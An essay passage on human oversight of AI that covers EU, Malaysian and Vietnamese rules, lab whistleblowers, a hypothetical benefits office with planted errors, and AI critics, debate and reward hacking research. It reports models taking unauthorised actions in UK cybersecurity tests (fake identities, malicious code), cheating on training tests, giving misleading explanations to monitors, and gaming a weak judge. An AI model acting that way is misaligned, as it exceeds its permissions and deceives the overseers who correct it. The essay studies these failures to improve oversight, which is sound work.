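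The condition is hardest to meet when the mistake is a failure to act. The promoter could block a canonisation and Wei could refuse to sign an order, but when Israeli intelligence kept assuming that Hamas was deterred, there was no order to stop. An organisation could create a point at which to object by making its important assumptions expire every few months. The people who relied on an assumption would then have to renew it in writing and answer the strongest case against it in front of someone who had not helped to form it.

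## Can the same protections be built into human oversight of AI?

Someone who disagrees with an AI system at work may be disputing one of its outputs or the decision to use it at all. A benefits officer who thinks a system has wrongly refused a claim can often settle the question by rechecking one file. An engineer who thinks their company shouldn't release a model is arguing with their managers about a decision that could affect millions of people. Both need what the more successful critics in churches and states had: a duty to object, competence, access to the evidence, safety from reprisal, and a decision-maker who has to answer them before acting.

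### The reviewer's desk

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rules for people like the benefits officer. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The current oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers of these systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it with a button or something similar. Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

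None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox points out that regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this restriction.

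Article 14 lets a reviewer object but doesn't oblige them to, so a manager can still treat an objection as a choice to make trouble. The Act comes closer to imposing a duty when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although there are exceptions for police and border work. Declining to confirm a match is therefore an ordinary part of the job. But the rule covers only matches, so nobody has to check when the system fails to recognise someone.

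The wording on automation bias is weaker still, since warnings gave only partial protection in Vicente and Matute's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. It also examines how hard the rule would be to enforce. An inspector would struggle to prove that a caseworker had been unaware of their own bias, even though an office could easily prove that its staff had attended a training course.

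The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how to measure competence. The July amendments also softened a separate rule on AI literacy. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

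Malaysia has been more tentative. In March 2025 its data protection department proposed a right to have a person review an automated decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025). The guideline that followed in April 2026 recommends reviewers who are "proactive, purposeful, authoritative and competent", but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* lists this among best practices that organisations "may wish to consider". Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026) adds that the guideline isn't legally binding, though it shows what the regulator expects.

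The guideline treats denying someone's legal right to a social benefit as a serious decision. But the data protection act behind it doesn't apply to government agencies (LexBlog, 2026), which are the bodies most likely to deny that right. A proposed AI law may fill some of the gap, because one of its principles, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), is that AI must not put important decisions "entirely beyond human review".

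The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since March 2026, prohibits people from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human supervision. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to make sure that people can intervene, but its article on those systems doesn't require these people to be competent. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* suggests that an organisation might break the law merely by letting its staff's judgment deteriorate, though this relies on a broad reading of "disabling".

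The same article shows why reviewers' competence matters. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. These radiologists were experts who objected rarely, and the tool evidently had weaknesses they could see. A reviewer who disagrees with a much more accurate system should expect to be wrong most of the time. An office can't know whether its reviewers' overrides are likely to be right until it has measured how well both the system and the reviewers perform.

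Good reviewers also need the right evidence. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 field study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, followed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine work. It divides effective oversight into four parts: knowing what a system can and can't do, observing what it does, controlling it, and intervening in time. Passi and Singh found that the makers of agents mostly provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to judge when to press it.

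In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so anyone checking only the answer would have passed it. When the scientists looked at the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, which happened to be close to average. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which preserves this kind of evidence, but someone still has to read the logs to find such errors.

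These rules are weakest on protecting reviewers. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 forbids an employer to discipline a reviewer whose override turns out to be wrong, so they would do little to reassure a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says reviewers should have enough authority and independence to challenge decisions. It is hard for reviewers to be independent if their manager bought the system and has promised savings from it.

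A reviewer under Article 14 formally has more power than the Promoter of the Faith, who could delay a case but not decide it. But a reviewer who expects to be wrong when disagreeing with a very accurate system may prefer to do nothing. The Act doesn't require any way to hold a decision while someone else checks it, except for remote identification. Passi and Singh come closer to what reviewers need when they recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, demand a rerun, escalate a concern, or contest an output before anyone relies on it.

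### The decision to use or release a system

A reviewer who keeps finding the same mistake has found a problem with the whole system that correcting individual files won't fix. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, not AI. It averaged benefit claimants' yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayments from people whose earnings had actually varied. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the debts were wrong and wrote to the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

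Article 26 would help a little in such a case. An organisation with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator. But the organisation itself decides whether it has such a reason, and a department that ignored Taylor's letter could presumably have ignored this duty too.

The dissenters at AI companies include some of the people who know the systems best. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition could push even a careful company to take greater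 risks.

In November, Axios reported similar doubts among many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. Some thought their companies' strongest models could not be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries, that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These anonymous sources can't show how common such views are, since worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist than contented ones.

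OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Both replies describe general caution and don't commit either company to answering a particular objection before it trains or uses a particular model.

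These employees are in some ways better placed than courtiers, because they are competent, they have seen the evidence, and at least one was willing to agree publicly with a colleague who had just resigned. Their main difficulty is that a company can listen to an objection, sympathise with it and carry on. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The point about competitors may be true, but a company could give the same answer to any objection, so someone outside the company should judge whether that answer is good enough in each case.

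Whistleblower laws protect some of these people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

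This is progress. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned, and the company dropped the practice. But the Californian law covers only staff whose job involves managing serious risks, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, as Axios's sources did. The European law covers breaches, so it may not protect an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous when the company has broken no rule.

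Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for a salary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The Future of Life Institute, which evaluates the companies' policies, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall in its summer 2026 index, and gave both a D+ for their handling of existential risks. Evaluators like these can embarrass a company but can't force it to delay a model's release.

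In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company had always promised to act in such a case. The same month, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both decisions may have been right, but each company wrote its own rule and judged whether it had met it. The Church had tried to avoid this by separating the promoter, the advocate and the judges.

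Oversight may also need to delay a model's internal use rather than its public release. Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", but its staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a model might escape control or sabotage its developer's work, the danger begins when the company's own staff start using it, so a second opinion just before the public launch would come months late.

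### What makes an AI system harder to question than a ruler

Wei Zheng could hold up a conscription order by refusing to sign it. An AI agent may take dozens of steps while its user is still reading about the first. Small early errors, such as misreading a file, then affect every later step, and some can't be undone. Organisations can slow an agent down by making it ask for permission, but if it asks too often, people stop reading the requests, as Anthropic found with its coding agent.

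People overseeing AI also have too much to read. Critics of a king's council rarely had this problem, though the council could keep secrets from them. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces lay farthest apart from west to east. The log ran to 7,230 words.

Asking the system for a shorter explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation may be wrong, and a reviewer who relies on it lets the system choose the evidence about its own conduct. Passi and Singh consider an agent's account of its own actions a poor substitute for proper records. Axios's sources said some internal models had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

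A reviewer with no real control may still get the blame for a failure, which protects the organisation. Passi and Singh call this a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Unlike the promoter's office, which existed to make objections safe, such a reviewer is there partly to protect someone else. Doctors who approve AI diagnoses already worry about something similar.

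### What makes it easier to check

Anyone can ask an AI system the same question 20 times, changing one detail each time, without it remembering its earlier answers, which was impossible with Alexander. If a benefits system refuses a claim when the applicant lists weekly wages but grants it when the same wages appear as a monthly total, at least one decision is wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without knowing which. The biologists in the Data & Society study reran tasks because one success showed only that an agent could sometimes find the answer. Matching answers don't prove that a system is right, since it can repeat the same error 20 times.

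An organisation can also test a system on old cases whose answers it already knows. A court had no set of past wars on which to test a king's judgment. The fruit-fly test shows one limit of this method. A system can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so testers should examine its working in at least some of the cases it gets right.

The same approach works on reviewers. Airports use software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The airport learns how many threats each screener catches, which it couldn't learn from real bombs because there are so few.

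Planted threats may also keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of very accurate AI is in a similar position because errors are rare. The ICO warns that human review may fail without structured testing, and planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, is an obvious way to test reviewers.

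Planting errors shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that are planted. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners had been tested with planted images for years. The undercover tests also covered metal detectors, passenger searches and the rest of the checkpoint process, which planted images do not test. Similarly, an organisation that plants only simple arithmetic errors will learn little about whether its reviewers notice a misread medical report.

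### A benefits office

A hypothetical office decides 2,000 housing benefit claims a month. Its AI system recommends granting 1,600 and refusing 400, and 20 of those refusals are wrong. A caseworker reads all 400 refusals, mixed with 100 randomly chosen approvals so that a claim's presence in the queue doesn't reveal the AI's recommendation. The caseworker records a decision and the main reason for it before seeing what the AI recommended.

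If the caseworker and the AI agree, the office sends the letter. If they disagree, the caseworker can't reverse the decision, and the manager can't approve it. The software holds the claim and sends it to a senior officer outside the caseworker's team, who sees both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the AI. The senior officer can phone the claimant, ask for a missing document, or run the system again with the disputed fact corrected. The officer has five working days to decide and must answer the losing side's main reason in writing. Anyone already receiving the benefit keeps it in the meantime, and if the officer misses the deadline, the office pays a new claimant provisionally.

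Suppose the caseworker is right 90% of the time and the senior officer 95%, and their errors are independent. The caseworker will dispute 56 of the 400 refusals, and the monthly result depends on how those disputes are resolved.

| What happens to the disputed refusals | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer stands | 20 | 0 |
| The caseworker reverses it at once | 2 | 38 |
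| The senior officer decides | About 3 | About 2 |

Immediate reversal spares only about one more claimant a month than the second check does, and it adds 36 wrong payments. Someone might still prefer it because leaving a poor family without rent money is much worse than overpaying another. Real results would be less tidy, because the AI, the caseworker and the senior officer could all misread the same confusing payslip.

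Each month a separate test team adds to the queue 20 old claims that the AI system wrongly refused and a tribunal later granted, with the names and details changed. Immediately after each review, the software shows the caseworker whether they caught the mistake, and it removes the claim before any letter goes out. Wrong refusals now make up nearly 10% of the refusals in the queue, up from 5%, so the caseworker has more reason to stay alert. After six months and 120 planted claims, the office can estimate a typical caseworker's detection rate to within about five percentage points.

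The office assesses caseworkers on these planted claims and a similar set of correct refusals, so that nobody can score well by doubting everything. It never assesses them on how often they agree with the AI or how often the senior officer backs them. A caseworker who raises an honest doubt has done the job properly, even if the doubt turns out to be wrong.

The office also needs a rule for cases like Colleen Taylor's. If the senior officer upholds three doubts of the same kind in a month, for example about people with irregular wages, the office stops using the system for those claims and decides them by hand. Before the office can use the system for those claims again, an official who had no part in buying it must publish an answer to the doubts.

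The first check, at 15 minutes a claim, would take most of one caseworker's month, and the disputed claims would take some of a senior officer's time. A finance director would probably notice the cost of this staff time long before noticing that 17 fewer people a month were losing their housing benefit by mistake.

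## Can an AI system serve as the devil's advocate?

A second check mostly takes up people's time, so an organisation might prefer to have an AI system raise the objections. An AI critic also has no salary, office or family for a ruler to threaten.

Roberts's *The Devil's Advocate* makes the case for using an AI tool, the Critical Friend, as a devil's advocate. Roberts and colleagues at Dragonfly Thinking have been trying it out. Roberts calls it "a devil without a career to lose" and imagines a company using it for a week. On Monday, a team pitches a new strategy and everyone nods. On Tuesday, the AI emails a twelve-page critique, which people read alone. On Wednesday, the technical lead points to the section on old software, a worry the lead shared but couldn't safely raise alone. On Thursday, a revised plan goes forward. Every major plan gets a critique automatically, so nobody has to take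 the blame for asking for one.

An AI critic also doesn't get tired the way Anthropic's testers did after 50 permission requests. It can study many cases at once, whereas a single promoter had to study every candidate for sainthood.

Kuran's thresholds suggest that an AI critic could also lead people to object. In the example of the ten officers, the second was waiting for two others to object. If he had counted an AI critic as one of them, he would have objected too, and the rest would have followed.

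But the people whose plans an AI criticises may also control its settings. Taizong could dismiss Wei Zheng but couldn't adjust him to object less often. A manager who finds twelve pages of criticism tiresome can ask the AI for two, or for a more encouraging tone. A sycophantic AI may soften its criticism without being asked.

### Arguing against a group

In the simplest arrangement, a language model follows a group's discussion, works out which option the group prefers, and posts an argument against it. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tried this with groups making decisions with AI advice. They found signs that a second AI arguing against the first one's recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on it.

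Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a newer model in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group members could identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

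In two-thirds of the groups, an AI system read each new message and scored from 0 to 100 how much each of three responses would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that response. The AI did not have the candidates' ratings.

Of the 92 groups with AI, 52 chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

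This is a big improvement, but the devil's advocate may have contributed little to it, because Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of message only together. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous, so the AI may have helped partly by persuading the last member to agree with the others, which is roughly the opposite of a devil's advocate's job. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 281 groups, in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information but didn't significantly change their decisions.

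The members of these groups were equals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups with unequal power, which are closer to a court. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors", whom they steered towards a safe option, and one "junior", whom they steered towards a bolder one. In one version, an AI system posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question.

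Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion when the AI argued back. One said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." But groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time across the whole experiment. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

Roberts reports the opposite experience, that people find criticism easier to take from a machine with no motives of its own, but gives no figures and has a product to promote. Both accounts could still be right, because criticism that doesn't sting may also be easier to ignore.

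In another version, juniors could privately send their objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and less satisfied than they did with no AI. Some had expected the AI to win their opinion more attention, but saw the seniors dismiss it. Like court fools, juniors who spoke through the AI were protected but lacked standing.

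People discount human devil's advocates who are only playing a role, and an AI critic is nearly always playing one. Sincerity may matter even when the judge is also an AI. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters were more persuasive to AI judges when they defended a view they already favoured.

An AI that objects to everything could make matters worse. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that moderate AI criticism improves decisions, but too much overloads the group until people stop wanting to use the AI. This is a hypothesis, but a junior in that study had already concluded that it was better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same.

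### A critic for another model

In a second arrangement, one AI model produces an answer and another looks for faults in it. A judge reads the answer and the criticism, then decides whether to accept the answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this arrangement to train a Google model on hard mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker AI model, standing in for a future supervisor who knows less than the system it supervises. Training worked like this:

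1. The model, in the role of "Alice", writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of "Bob", reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned more reward in each role.

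Without Bob, the model learned to please the judge, whose approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This problem is called reward hacking. With Bob, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then held up. Training the model against the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The peak rose only slightly, but the stability matters more. When nobody has the right answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

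This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right, because length swayed the judge. The researchers admit that the limit sometimes stopped Bob from explaining a good objection properly.

### Two models and a human judge

The third arrangement is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI models defend different answers to the same question and respond to each other over several rounds, and then a person chooses between the answers. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable.

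Early tests of debate in 2022 found no benefit. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote from the hidden story, so the experiment mostly showed that debate can pass on information. It provided less evidence about whether debate can change the mind of someone who already has an opinion.

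Two later experiments tested that. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known technical topics. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

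| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Technical topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Technical topics, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the single adviser didn't help in either. The 16-point gain on technical topics probably overstates the benefit of debate. There were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would score about 50%, and some of the improvement among people who started at 41% may be due to an unluckily low first score. Another group in the same experiment rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, which is a fairer guide, although that gain could be due to chance. Discussing the debate with one another afterwards brought no further gain.

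The debaters in both experiments mostly argued straightforwardly. To study what happens when one side uses tricks, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading early emphasis, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

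These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. That is slightly more than the entire benefit of debate in the COVID-19 experiment, though the tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical debater's rhetoric might have less effect. But training that rewards a model for winning would similarly select for tricks that work.

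Debate may also be least reliable with the most capable systems, where people most need it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but all four failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

A critic can't point out an error it shares. If an AI system gets 100 cases wrong and its critic would have made the same mistake in 80 of them, the critic can catch at most 20, and its silence about the other 80 will look like confirmation.

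Copies of one model share a great many errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies forecasting together were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The standard formula is

independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of copies and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was about 0.68. If r were 0, ten copies would count as ten forecasters, and if it were 1, they would count as one. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

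Using another company's model as the critic helps less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text and then went through similar training.

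Those correlations are less worrying than they look, because two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered "50%" would have a correlation of 1, since they would miss by the same amount in the same direction every time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

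Criticism can be useful even when the critic shares its training with the system it criticizes. Alice and Bob were the same model, and Bob still helped the judge, perhaps because finding a fault in a finished solution is often easier than avoiding the fault when writing one.

Mixing models does seem to help when they discuss a case together. Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels of seven and gave some of them false beliefs about the topic. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave way to the majority more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%). On mixed panels, they gave way less often when right (11.1%) than when wrong (27.8%). The judges on mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

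Some products already send the same question to several models. Engelland, in *Why consensus is not verification*, describes one from Perplexity that queries Claude, GPT and Gemini each time and treats disagreement as a reason to slow down. That is sensible, but Engelland also calls agreement between AI advisers "your green light", which is hard to reconcile with the article's warning that models share blind spots.

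### When people defer to the critic

An AI critic may also be too convincing. In the COVID-19 experiment, when the single adviser correctly contradicted people who had started with a wrong answer, 75% changed their minds. This suggests people could tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, but when the adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, only 49% kept it.

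A critic that objected to everything would do serious harm. Suppose an AI system is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and a critic argues against all 10,000 answers. If the critic persuades the reviewer in 75 of the 100 cases where the system is wrong, it corrects 75 errors. If it also persuades the reviewer in 1% of the other cases, it adds 99 errors. To do more good than harm, the critic would have to be more than 99 times as persuasive when it was right as when it was wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, the adviser was about one and a half times as persuasive when it was right.

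The critic's objections should therefore lead to another check instead of a reversal, and the critic should be free to say that it has found nothing wrong. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing a version of Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. These instructions make its objections more informative, but they remove the duty to object, which protected human critics. An AI critic needs that protection less, since nobody can punish it.

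Giving people arguments for both possible answers seems safer than giving them one critic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time and let them question it about law, medicine and an invented language. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This half moved less towards the AI's own choice and did better when it was wrong. But the AI was right on 75% of the questions, and there was no clear improvement overall. Both groups ended up slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

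A critic can also make people's opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers worked from the same AI-written critique. They gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to prove much, but if the critique did make their scores more alike, it reduced the disagreement that a devil's advocate is supposed to encourage.

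Other people may side with the critic too. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes research in which people consulted a chatbot playing a human doctor. The doctor then asked an AI system for a second opinion, and the doctor's credibility could depend on whether the AI agreed. A doctor who expects this has a reason not to ask for the second opinion.

People have more reason to defer to an AI critic on factual questions than on personal ones. Someone reading a scan or checking a legal citation knows that there is a right answer and that the AI may well be better at finding it. The people who abandoned correct answers about COVID-19 were in that position. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a brother, however, knows the brother, has to live with the decision, and can reasonably think the AI is no better placed to find the right answer.

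Roberts's timetable would need only small changes to guard against this kind of deference. On Monday evening, before the AI's critique arrives, each team member could send their own doubts in writing to someone outside the team. The technical lead's worry about the old software would then be on record even if the AI missed it. On Wednesday the team could compare these doubts with the AI's, starting with those only a person had raised, and the plan's sponsor would have to answer the most serious ones in writing before Thursday.
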